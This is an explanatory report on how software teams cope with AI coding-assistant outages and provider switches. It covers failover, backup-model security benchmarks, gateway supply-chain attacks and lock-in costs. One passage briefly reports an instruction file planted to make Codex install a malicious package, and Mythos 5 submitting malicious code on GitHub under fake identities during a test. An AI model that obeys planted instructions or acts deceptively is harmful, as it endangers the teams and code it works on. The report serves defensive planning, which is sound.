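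A developer looking for a substitute can also land on a fake one. Between April and June 2026, criminals bought Google ads that imitated Claude, Codex, Cursor and other developer tools. SecuriTricks' *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* (2026) reports over 2,000 victims. The malware stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. Fadilpašić's *Experts warn Claude feature hijacked by hackers to launch major malware campaign* (2026) describes how attackers used Claude's chat-sharing feature to make their instructions look legitimate.

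Such fakes can be hard to spot even after installation. In April, Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude site installs malware that gives attackers access to your computer* (2026) described an installer that provided a working copy of Claude while malware ran in the background. Laurente-Ticong's *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (2026) reported that fake Claude Code installers were still spreading through search ads in October.

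These campaigns found victims without an outage. An outage would probably send more people towards them, because developers would naturally try reinstalling the broken tool, and many would start with a web search.

The June shutdown coincided with a rise in registrations of suspicious web addresses. BforeAI's *Fable, Claude, and Mythos Ban* (2026) counted 61 new ones related to Fable, Claude or Mythos from 15 to 21 June, up from 15 the week before. BforeAI, which sells protection against fake sites, calls all 117 addresses in its collection malicious but admits that some were speculative or inactive. The collection includes protest sites and a shop selling "FreeFable" merchandise. BforeAI documents no infections. Fable 5 was brand new, so some imitators would surely have appeared without the shutdown.

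### Is the backup model's code less secure?

In a recent benchmark of six models, switching between the top two would barely change the share of secure code, but switching to the weakest would change it noticeably. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 programming tasks from 150 known vulnerabilities. They removed the affected code from each project and asked an agent to write it again as a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security.

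Afterwards, hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether the original attack still succeeded. One task was to rebuild a service that attaches storage drives by running a system command. All six models' versions passed the ordinary tests, but only four supplied the drive's details to the command safely. The other two put the details into text that the system would execute, so anyone who could edit them could add their own commands.

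| Model | Tasks with working code | Tasks with working and secure code | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol is two tasks out of 450, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored low for working and secure code mainly because of code that didn't work, which ordinary tests would catch. Ordinary tests would not reveal the security lost by switching from Fable 5 to Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 produced working code slightly more often than any other model, but 82% of that code was vulnerable, compared with 72% of Fable 5's.

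These rates don't apply to everyday code, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases. Each model tried each task only once. Several of the researchers work on Qwen, and they used Qwen3.8-Max to help write the tests and instructions, although the model's middling score gives little sign that it benefited.

The wording of the request mattered more than the choice among most of these models. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's score for code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and GLM-5.3's rose from 21.3% to 38.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. If a team's usual assistant reads a file of security instructions, the team can copy that file to the backup in a few minutes. Leaving it out could weaken security more than the change of model does.

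Two equally good models can introduce different vulnerabilities. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both wrote secure code for the same 62 tasks, but each also succeeded on about 50 tasks where the other failed. A reviewer who has learned the usual assistant's common mistakes may therefore look in the wrong places after a switch.

The agent software around the model also affects security. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), average security scores ranged from 17.4% with Claude Code to 23.3% with another agent program, SWE-agent. In *DualGauge* (2025), one agent program did worse than another running the same OpenAI model. A team should test the exact combination of model and agent program it would use in an emergency, because a model's good score may not hold with different agent software.

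If a team merges insecure code from a backup during an outage, the usual assistant could also copy the flaws when it returns, even if it is a better model. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects where similar existing code was either secure or insecure. In real C and C++ projects, the agents' new code was secure 35.4% less often on average when the existing code was insecure. The effect was much smaller for new web applications placed beside unrelated ones.

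### More suppliers and more keys

To switch providers quickly, a team may install a gateway, a program that passes requests from the team's coding tools to whichever AI provider is working. The gateway needs a key for each provider, and it may run on a computer that holds other secrets. Attackers who compromise the gateway may get all of these keys and secrets.

That danger became real on 24 March 2026, when someone uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM, a popular gateway, to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an outside server. The company believes the attack began with a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases.

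LiteLLM says the compromised package was available for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives times almost three hours apart. LiteLLM also warned anyone who had installed the package during a period of more than five hours, so customers would have been unwise to rely on the 40-minute figure. Some could have received the compromised version without choosing to install it, because other AI tools install LiteLLM automatically.

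Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of the software it needed. People who stayed on an older version that day were also unaffected. This is a strong reason to install and test a gateway before an outage, since a developer who installs one during an emergency gets whatever version is available then and has little time to check it.

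Getting a familiar tool from another source can also be risky. On 29 October, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's official channels were unaffected. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) reports that Cursor removed the tampered version.

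Neither attack had anything to do with an outage. They show a cost of being prepared for one, which a little arithmetic makes clearer. If n suppliers each have a chance q of leaking a team's secrets in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each supplier independently has a 1% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is 1% with one supplier and 3.9% with four, such as two AI providers, a gateway and an extra cloud host. A second provider helps keep work going because the team needs only one of them to be up, but the team's code and keys stay secret only if every supplier that holds them stays secure.

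A team can still keep a backup and reduce the damage from a leak by restricting the gateway's keys to AI models, setting a low spending limit on them, and running the gateway separately from computers that hold customer data. It should also cancel backup keys it no longer needs, because a thief could use a forgotten key without anyone noticing.

### Catching up too fast

Reviewers facing a backlog of delayed changes may be tempted to lower their standards. Suppose a team reviews 200 changes in the first days after the assistant returns, and four of them contain a serious security flaw. If reviewers hurry and catch two of the flawed changes instead of their usual three, two reach customers instead of one, even though every merged change has an approval on record.

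These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect would depend on how much reviewers hurried. Releasing the delayed changes gradually would remove much of the pressure.

When the assistant returns, it can help check the code the team merged without it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Such a review is worthwhile, but it would still miss about three flaws in ten. Wu and colleagues found that models succeed on different tasks, which suggests using another company's model for the review.

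### Could an outage make a team safer?

Losing the assistant could slow the buildup of security flaws if the team's AI normally adds flaws faster than it removes them. For example, a team might introduce six flaws a week with AI and repair four, so that two more accumulate. Without AI, it writes less code, introduces two flaws and repairs one, so only one more accumulates. A second team might introduce flaws at the same rates but use AI to repair 25 old ones a week. If it can repair only five by hand, a week without AI leaves it with 16 more flaws than it would have had.

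Few teams know which of these they resemble, because they would have to count flaws that nobody has found yet. For the first team, much of the benefit is temporary, because the agents will write most of the postponed code once they are available again, with roughly the same share of flaws.

Attackers use AI too, so an outage at a provider may also interrupt some of them. Defenders can count on this less in a withdrawal like the one in June, because the US government can't switch off a model that an attacker has already downloaded. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who signed the letter, told Axios that open-source Chinese models weren't far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws.

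There is a stronger case that stopping agents removes a danger. An agent with permission to run commands and change a live system can do harm by mistake or because someone has tricked it, but not while it is cut off from its model. In October, the security company Forever Security described an instruction file found in a Downloads folder and written to make Codex install a malicious package. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 caused real harm during a test in July by submitting malicious code on GitHub under fake identities.

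The assistant's keys and permissions remain active while it is offline, so a thief who has copied the keys can still use them. A team that expects to be without the assistant for long should suspend both. Giving the same permissions to a barely tested backup agent could leave the team less safe than it was before the outage.

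## What makes switching to another provider hard?

A team that changes AI providers has to redo much of the work it did to fit its tools, tests and habits to the old provider. In most experiments, a new model does only slightly worse with the old setup, but occasionally it does much worse, so the team has to test everything to find out how well the new model works.

Economists call the expense of changing suppliers a switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that customers who face such costs may stay with a supplier even after a rival becomes better or cheaper, which gives the supplier power over them. Suppliers anticipate this, so they compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars. That early competition can make up for the lack of competition later, so lock-in doesn't always leave customers worse off overall.

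A buyer gains by moving when

Y × (g + r) > C

where Y is the number of years it expects to stay with the new provider, g is the yearly gain from lower prices or better work, r is the yearly reduction in expected losses from disruption, and C is the cost of moving.

Suppose moving would take the online shop's ten developers 200 hours in total, and the new provider would save them the equivalent of 60 hours a year. A long withdrawal would lose them 384 hours, and the chance of one each year is 10% with the old provider and 5% with the new one. The lower risk therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 384, or about 19 hours a year, which brings the total benefit to about 79. At that rate, the team would recover the 200 hours in about two and a half years. If it plans only two years ahead, it should stay, and the old provider could raise its price by the equivalent of another 20 hours a year without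 losing the customer.

### Where the costs come from

| What the team has built up | Why it may not carry over |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Wording that corrects one model's habits can mislead another |
| Agent settings | Permissions and shortcuts may use one program's format |
| Connected tools | Each connection may need new logins, and the new model may use the tools differently |
| Tests of the assistant | The expected answers may copy the old model's wording |
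| Stored history | Old conversations may stay with the old provider |
| Security approval | Legal and security staff have to review another company |
| Committed spending | The team may have paid the old provider in advance |
| Staff knowledge | People know which of the old model's answers to double-check |

Some of these difficulties arise even when a team switches between models from the same provider. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra is already more concise than earlier models. Developers also have to remove some settings from their requests, including the one that controls randomness. Connected tools work through only one of OpenAI's two main interfaces. After certain model changes, that interface drops the record of the model's earlier reasoning, so the model may repeat work or give worse answers.

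Tests can mislead a team when it switches models. tianpan.co's *Model Migration Bills You Twice* (2026) argues that saved answers reflect the old model's wording and that automated graders look for its typical mistakes. A good new model could therefore fail these tests. This is an engineer's argument without measurements, but it is a reason to prefer tests that run the code. A test that checks whether the invoice export includes the 31st works equally well for any model.

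Security approval can rule out a model before anyone tests its quality. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Internal checks on bias, licensing and where data would be stored eliminated many candidates and left 11. Approval also slowed the Pentagon's replacement of Claude.

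Some cloud customers pay for two or three years in advance to get a discount, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. If the contract doesn't allow refunds, a team that switches early can't recover that money and must also pay the new provider.

### How well do instructions carry over?

Instructions written for one model usually work with another, though often less well than instructions adapted to it. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts tuned for GPT-4o on three other models, using five sets of programming problems. Automatically adapting the prompts raised each model's average score by about five and a half percentage points. The gains varied widely by task. In a test of repairing real software, OpenAI's o3 solved 27% more problems with adapted prompts than with unadapted ones, while GPT-4o solved only 2.5% more. All these models are old now, and newer ones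 may be less sensitive to wording.

Researchers at Amazon found smaller gains on a different task, extracting product details from catalogue text. In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos et al., 2026), they report that adaptation raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points out of 100. For the two Claude models, it also tripled the cost of each request. They estimate that the work takes about 60 person-days per model by hand and two with their automated method. The 60-day figure is the same for all five models listed, so it is probably a rough estimate, but few teams would work even half that long to gain one point.

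At Verint, the old prompt did about as well as the adapted versions. The format of the answers caused more trouble. Casey and colleagues dropped two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they couldn't reliably produce the structured output that Verint's software expected. Adding a few examples to the prompt fixed a similar problem with a Qwen model. Venkataraman and colleagues also found that the meaning of instructions transfers well, while formatting rules often need changes. A software team's automated steps, such as a review whose result another program has to read, may therefore fail before anyone notices a decline in the code.

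Moving heavily tuned prompts to another model seems riskier than moving plain ones. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model improved another's puzzle-solving in 31 of 49 pairings and harmed it in 16. The prompt that most helped the model it was tuned for made five of seven others worse. On a reasoning test in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. Both studies compared a borrowed prompt with the new model's ordinary performance, whereas Wang and colleagues compared it with an adapted prompt. A borrowed prompt can therefore improve a model's performance but still work less well than an adapted one.

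### Does an agent work as well in different software?

A team that leaves a provider may also have to leave that provider's agent software. The best evidence suggests changing this software usually makes little difference to how many tasks the agent completes. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three agent programs, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs to see how much results varied by chance. On the larger of their two software-repair sets, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons. On the hardest tasks, changing the program altered about as many results as running the same program twice.

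One exception was a Qwen model that did eight to nine points worse in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit. Another was a DeepSeek model that did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Cost varied more than success, and for one model the most expensive program cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

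Claude Opus 5.5 completed 95.1% of the repairs in Claude Code and 93.4% in OpenCode. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office-style workflows in several languages, found a larger gap. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code but 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. The different tasks may explain why this gap is larger. A poor connection between an agent program and a test can also produce large gaps. Liu and Han cite a study in which one agent program scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

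A setup customised for one model can help or hurt another. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a security-repair setup built for one model lowered a second model's success rate by 12.2 points and raised a third's by 24.5 points. A setup built for the third model raised its rate by 32.2 points. Two other studies found only gains. A setup built with GPT-5.3-Codex helped all six other models in *MemoHarness* (2026), and one built with GPT-5.4 helped in all five other settings in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026). A team should try its existing setup with the new model first, but can't assume it will help.

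### What happens when a model retires

Model retirements show how software projects behave when they have to switch models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the projects were applications that send requests to a model, so they are only a rough guide to teams that use coding assistants.

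An estimated 82% of the moves came after the old model had shut down, and the median delay was 39 days. Some of these projects were no longer in active use, and only 40% of the late changes that Kim's coders checked were repairs to a live service. More notice seems to help. With two to four months' notice, about 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 13% after OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its interfaces.

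The code changes were usually small. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of six added lines, while those with agents or connected tools needed 63. Applications built on a model that the team had trained further on its own data needed 693, because that training doesn't carry over. These counts don't include testing time. Some failures were easy to miss. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model became unavailable.

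Among projects that named their new model, only 8% changed provider, and another 16% added a second one. Projects that reported a failure were no more likely to switch. Kim calls model retirement a "forced upgrade funnel" for providers. Lock-in could explain why so few projects switched, but so could satisfaction with the provider's newer model, and the code changes don't show which explanation is right.

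Some projects already sent their requests through a layer of software that supports several providers. Their changes added a median of 20 lines, compared with eight for projects without such a layer, so the figures don't clearly support Kim's conclusion that a layer makes the change smaller. The projects with a layer may simply have been more complex. Of the moves made by projects with a layer, 70% were still late.

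Practice may be a more reliable way to make switching faster. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model, but only a couple of weeks once it had a set procedure. Kim found that projects facing another model retirement were just as likely to act late, but fixed the problem sooner, after a median of 22 days instead of 45.

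### Subscriptions that work only in some tools

A developer who uses independent agent software can change models without learning a new program. Providers can make such software expensive to use by limiting their cheaper subscriptions to their own tools.

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their normal allowance in outside tools such as OpenClaw, an independent agent program. To keep using those tools, subscribers had to buy extra usage or pay for each request through the API (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*). Anthropic blamed unsustainable demand. VentureBeat adds the technical reason that Anthropic designs its own tools to reuse text the model has already processed. The explanation is plausible, but the rule also gave subscribers a reason to stay in Claude Code.

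The policy then changed repeatedly. In May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside tools. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described how OpenAI used the dispute to attract heavy users. On 15 June, Anthropic paused the credit plan. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that outside tools still draw on the ordinary subscription allowance. Yet three weeks after the pause, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reported that one such tool billed a Claude subscriber by the token. A team that relies on this arrangement can check its bill after a small trial. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to several plans, which should make outside tools cheaper.

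OpenAI took the opposite approach and worked with OpenCode and other independent tools so that its subscribers could use them, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. That fits Farrell and Klemperer's account of suppliers competing for customers they don't yet have. OpenAI may not keep the same terms once those customers depend on it.

### Why switching may be getting easier

Developers do switch providers when the savings are large enough. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies left the code editor Cursor after its prices rose, and that some turned to open-source agent software that cut their bills by up to 97%. Verint's replacement models cost less than Claude 3 Haiku and answered more questions correctly, so the company had good reason to switch even without Haiku's retirement.

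Providers' programming interfaces have also become similar enough for software to translate between them. Liu and Han ran six models from other companies in Claude Code this way, and The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes developers doing the same to save money. Claude Code is therefore less tied to Anthropic's models than one would expect from its official menu.

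The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced, lets AI tools from different companies connect to the same outside programs. If the online shop's team has built an MCP connection to its customer-complaint system, another company's agent can probably use it once someone sets up the login and permissions.

AI can also do some of the work of switching. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* contains instructions for a coding agent updating a customer's software, and the agent fetches the latest guidance through MCP. In Kim's data, 43% of the code changes credited an AI coding assistant. But an agent needs a working model, so a team that has just lost its only provider can't count on this help.

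Surveys by Sonar and others found that many teams already use more than one model or coding tool. Their developers already know some of what they would need to learn for a switch, and their security staff may have approved the second company. For such a team, C in the formula could be a small fraction of the 200 hours in the example.

### What the EU Data Act changes

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers in the European Union a right to switch between cloud services. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It must then support the move over a 30-day transition, which it can extend to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Customers can take certain data and other digital assets with them.

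Under the EU Data Act, providers may charge no more than the direct cost of a switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing for it after that date. According to DLA Piper (2025), they can still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early if they disclosed it before the customer signed, and the right to switch also covers contracts from before September 2025. A team that uses two clouds at the same time can still face fees for moving data between them (cloudmagazin, 2026). The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if they serve customers there, which would include American companies.

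It is unclear whether the Act covers access to AI models. It applies to "data processing services", which give customers on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of configurable computing resources. According to Bird & Bird, these include rented infrastructure, development platforms, online software and newer kinds of online service. BCLP cautions that online software counts only if it offers scalable, elastic and configurable computing resources. Renting a cloud server to run an open-weight model should easily qualify. An API that returns a model's answers might qualify because the customer is using shared computers on demand, but a provider could argue that it sells answers and gives customers no computing resources to configure. The same uncertainty applies to Claude Code and Codex subscriptions.

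Even if the Act applies, it deals mainly with contracts, data and fees. The old provider must supply information and technical support, but it doesn't have to rebuild the service at the new company (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The team would still have to adapt its instructions, repeat its tests and learn what mistakes the new model makes. The Act's notice and transition periods suit a planned move much better than an outage or a sudden withdrawal like that of Fable 5.

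## Does a second provider or a local model solve the problem?

A second provider can keep a team working through most outages, as long as someone has tested it recently and the two services don't fail together. An open-weight model on the team's own computers can help when several providers fail at once, but a good one needs expensive hardware and someone to maintain it.

### How failover works

Failover, or switching to a backup service when the main one fails, starts with noticing the failure. Status pages are too slow for this. On 29 September, Anthropic posted its first notice 21 minutes after the errors began. A team's own software can react sooner by counting failed requests, for example treating the provider as down once half of the last 20 have failed. A single failure isn't enough to indicate an outage, because any busy service drops a request now and then.

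A failed request usually comes back with a numbered code, and the best response depends on the number.

| Code | Usual meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 401 | The login or key didn't work | Try another way of logging in, then switch |
| 404 | The model's name is wrong, or the provider has withdrawn it | Switch to another model at once |
| 429 | The team has sent too many requests | Wait, then switch if the code keeps coming back |
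| 500 to 599 | The provider has a fault or too much traffic | Retry a few times, then switch |

The error code can be wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported that Codex mistakenly rejected requests with code 429 during a fault of just over two hours on 2 June 2026. Software that relied on the code would have kept waiting for an allowance to renew when it hadn't run out.

Retries need a limit, such as three retries after roughly one, two and four seconds. Endless retries add traffic to a service that is already failing, and they multiply when several layers of software each retry. If a coding tool makes four attempts and the gateway behind it makes four attempts for each of those, one question becomes 16 requests. After the last attempt, the software should stop sending work to the failed provider and send one small request every few minutes to check whether it has recovered.

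New requests then go to the backup, using a different address, key and model name. Sometimes the nearest working substitute comes from the same provider. Prismix's *Issues with Codex* (2026) reports that during a Codex outage on 25 September, OpenAI told users after 21 minutes that they could regain access by logging in with an API key. But one company's products can also fail together. OpenAI (2026) explained that a faulty configuration update on 25 July had disrupted login and other functions across ChatGPT, the API and Codex.

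That incident also shows why a team shouldn't return to its usual provider immediately. OpenAI's engineers ended the first disruption after about 51 minutes by undoing the update. About an hour and a half later, an automated system applied the update again, and the services failed for another 34 minutes. A team that had waited two and a half hours after the first recovery before returning would have avoided the second failure.

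### Handing over a half-finished task

A developer can paste a simple question into another model's chat window, but an agent's unfinished work is harder to move. Suppose an agent has changed 12 of the 20 files needed to add a new tax rate to the online shop's invoices when its provider fails. The developer should first make sure that the old agent has stopped, or it may resume later and edit the same files as its replacement. Next, the developer saves the unfinished work separately from the main code and runs the tests. The new agent then needs the original request, the changes so far and a list of what remains. It usually can't use the first model's stored reasoning, so the reasons for some changes may be missing.

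Actions outside the code can do more damage. If the first agent has already emailed corrected invoices to half the customers, a new agent that starts from the beginning will email them again. The first agent therefore needs to log such actions and keep notes on its progress as it works, because it can't write anything once its model is unavailable. For a ten-minute task with no outside effects, it is simpler to throw away the changes and start again.

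### Why an unused backup often fails

A backup that worked in January may no longer work in July. Its key may have expired, its prepaid credit may have run out, or the provider may have retired the model. The account's usage limit may also have been high enough for one developer's test but too low for ten people working at once. Nobody notices these problems until someone tries to use the backup. OpenAI had a similar problem on 25 July, when an undetected bug kept engineers from properly blocking an update they had just removed.

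If there is a 2% chance each week that an unnoticed fault disables the backup, the chance that it still works after 26 weeks is 0.98²⁶, or about 59%. Sending a small part of each week's real work to the second provider would expose most of these faults early. It would also let developers adapt their instructions to the other model and learn its usual mistakes.

### How much downtime does a second provider remove?

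If two services are each unavailable 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.01 × 0.01 of the year, or about 0.9 hours. One service alone is down for 87.6 hours.

Real services share some weaknesses. Engineers call a fault that disables several supposedly separate services a common-cause failure, and the beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for it. If q is the share of time each service is down, and β is the fraction of that downtime with a common cause, then the share of time both are down is

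P = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If each service is down 1% of the time (q) and 10% of that downtime comes from causes they share (β), both are down at once for about 9.5 hours a year, more than ten times as long as if their outages were independent.

| Downtime with a common cause (β) | Hours a year when both are down |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 20% | 18.1 |
| 100% | 87.6 |

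In the model, both services have the same amount of downtime, a common fault always disables both for the same period, and all other faults are independent. Nobody appears to have measured β for AI providers, so the 10% is only an example.

Adding a third provider would reduce the 9.5 hours only to about 8.8, because a common fault in this model disables all three. Halving β would reduce them to 5.2. On these assumptions, a team gains more by choosing a backup that shares little with its main provider than by adding more providers.

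The formula also assumes that the switch is instant and always works. If outages last 80 minutes on average, 87.6 hours of downtime is about 66 outages a year. If a team lost ten minutes in each one before the backup took over, it would lose 11 hours a year, more than the time when both services are down. The two losses together come to about 20 hours, still far less than 87.6.

### The failures of 3 September 2026

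Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had trouble on the same Thursday morning in the United States. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

SpaceXAI's Grok failed first or nearly first. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that it was down for three and a half hours from 6:30 a.m. Pacific time (13:30 UTC). Anthropic had posted its first notice of errors at 13:26, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). OpenAI's fault began more than an hour later. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives OpenAI's times for the original error and its repair, but OpenAI's status page listed the incident as open for much longer.

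| Service | Time of the trouble (UTC) | Confirmed by the company? | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 13:30 to about 17:00 | Yes | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| Claude, including Claude Code | About 13:26 to 16:16 | Yes | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, with the incident open until 16:55 | Yes | A routing error |
| Gemini | Unclear | No | None |

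The evidence that Gemini also went down is weak. Lyon (2026), in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, found hundreds of user reports on the tracking site Downdetector, but Google's status page showed no fault. One user posted that a Gemini model was the only coding model still working. People may also report a working service as broken when they see that other services are down.

The three confirmed faults overlapped for at least 34 minutes, and for up to an hour and a half if OpenAI's service hadn't fully recovered by 15:17. By 15:25, Anthropic's newest models had recovered and only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems, so a developer using Opus 5 could have switched to Fable 5.1 and resumed work 51 minutes before the incident ended.

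Even so, the 34-minute overlap is far longer than independent faults would normally produce. With Claude Code at 99.38% uptime and Codex at 99.94%, independent faults would overlap for about two minutes a year, so 34 minutes is about 17 years' worth. The comparison is rough, because each company counts partial faults in its own way and this was one unusual day.

### Was there a shared cause?

Shared computers are a plausible explanation for the problems with Claude and Grok. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of one SpaceXAI site in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. A second Memphis site serves Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the maker of the code editor Cursor (Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*). On 3 September, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Cursor also reported problems that day with its Grok models, cloud agents and review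 agents.

The timing fits, but when Engadget reported the story, Anthropic hadn't said whether the Memphis outage affected it. Anthropic also rents computers from other companies, including Amazon and Google, so losing Memphis wouldn't necessarily stop Claude. A Memphis fault also wouldn't directly explain OpenAI's routing error. Xinhua reported the next day that there was no public confirmation of a common cause.

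Another theory is that people who had lost Grok and Claude rushed to OpenAI and overloaded it. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on* attributes this to users on X. OpenAI's trouble started 73 minutes after Grok's, which would have given people time to switch. But a routing error can happen without a surge in traffic, so the order of events is weak evidence.

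A rush of this kind may have happened one morning in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all failed. ChatGPT was down for nearly three hours and the other two recovered sooner, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Kowatek's *AI apocalypse?* reproduces an error page, apparently Perplexity's, with a message that a flood of questions had used up its capacity.

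Both providers could also fail at the same time by coincidence, since faults are frequent. NoCrash's *OpenAI outage on August 31, 2026* (2026) reported a five-hour OpenAI incident on 31 August, and Claude had one of about three and a half hours on 24 August. Suppose OpenAI has one noticeable fault a week at a random time. The chance that it begins during a particular three-hour Claude fault is 3 in 168, or 1.8%. With 25 such Claude faults a year, this would happen about once every two years. Overlaps would be more frequent if faults clustered in working hours. LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026) reported that the two also went down together on 20 April.

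Most plausibly, the Memphis outage stopped Grok and perhaps disrupted Claude, while OpenAI had a separate fault at about the same time. Customers can't easily check in advance whether two AI companies depend on the same supplier. In July, BTW Media reported that OpenAI was working with a "downstream infrastructure provider" to fix errors in its API, ChatGPT and Codex, but had not named that provider.

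### Where people go when a large service fails

The best evidence on how users react to an outage comes from 4 October 2021, when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down worldwide for about six hours. In *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, Valet (2026) analysed this outage with Dominik Rehse, using app and browser records from about 14,000 people in the United States and Spain.

Total device use fell by 13% in the United States and 7% in Spain during the outage. Most people who moved to another service had used one before. For every 100 minutes lost on Meta's services, Americans who had used a rival social network in the previous four weeks spent about eight more minutes on such networks, while those who hadn't spent only half a minute more. In Spain the figures were about 13 minutes and a tenth of a minute.

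Americans also spent little extra time on other social networks in the first three hours and switched to them mainly in the next three, while people in Spain switched immediately. Twitter had server trouble as new traffic arrived.

Unlike a social network, a coding assistant is useful even if one's friends don't use it, and developers at work have a stronger reason to find a substitute. But familiarity probably matters for them too. A developer who already uses Codex once a week can switch to it in minutes when Claude fails, while a colleague without an account may wait for Claude to return. Automatic failover could cause a worse rush to the backup provider than any Twitter faced, because thousands of companies' programs can switch within seconds.

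Suppose two providers each handle 100 units of traffic and can handle at most 120. If one fails and 30% of its traffic moves to the other, the other receives 130 units and starts turning requests away. The beta-factor model can include such a failure in β, the fraction of a provider's failures that affect both providers, but β will then grow as more companies set up automatic failover to the same few providers.

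### How good is an open-weight backup?

On well-defined coding tasks, the best open-weight models can come close to the leading commercial ones. In Wu and colleagues' security benchmark, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 produced working code about as often as Claude Fable 5, although Kimi-K3's code was more often insecure. Both come from Chinese companies that usually publish their models' files. The benchmark doesn't show how these models would handle a day-long agent task. Anthropic has also released newer versions of Fable since then.

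A team that wants to run such a model itself first needs enough memory. The files take up roughly

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

where parameters are the numbers that make up the model. Storing each one in four bits, a common way to save space, brings a model with 30 billion parameters down to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful laptop. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 2025, needs 500 gigabytes. That would fill more than six of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips before anyone had opened a conversation, so a team would want a server with at least eight.

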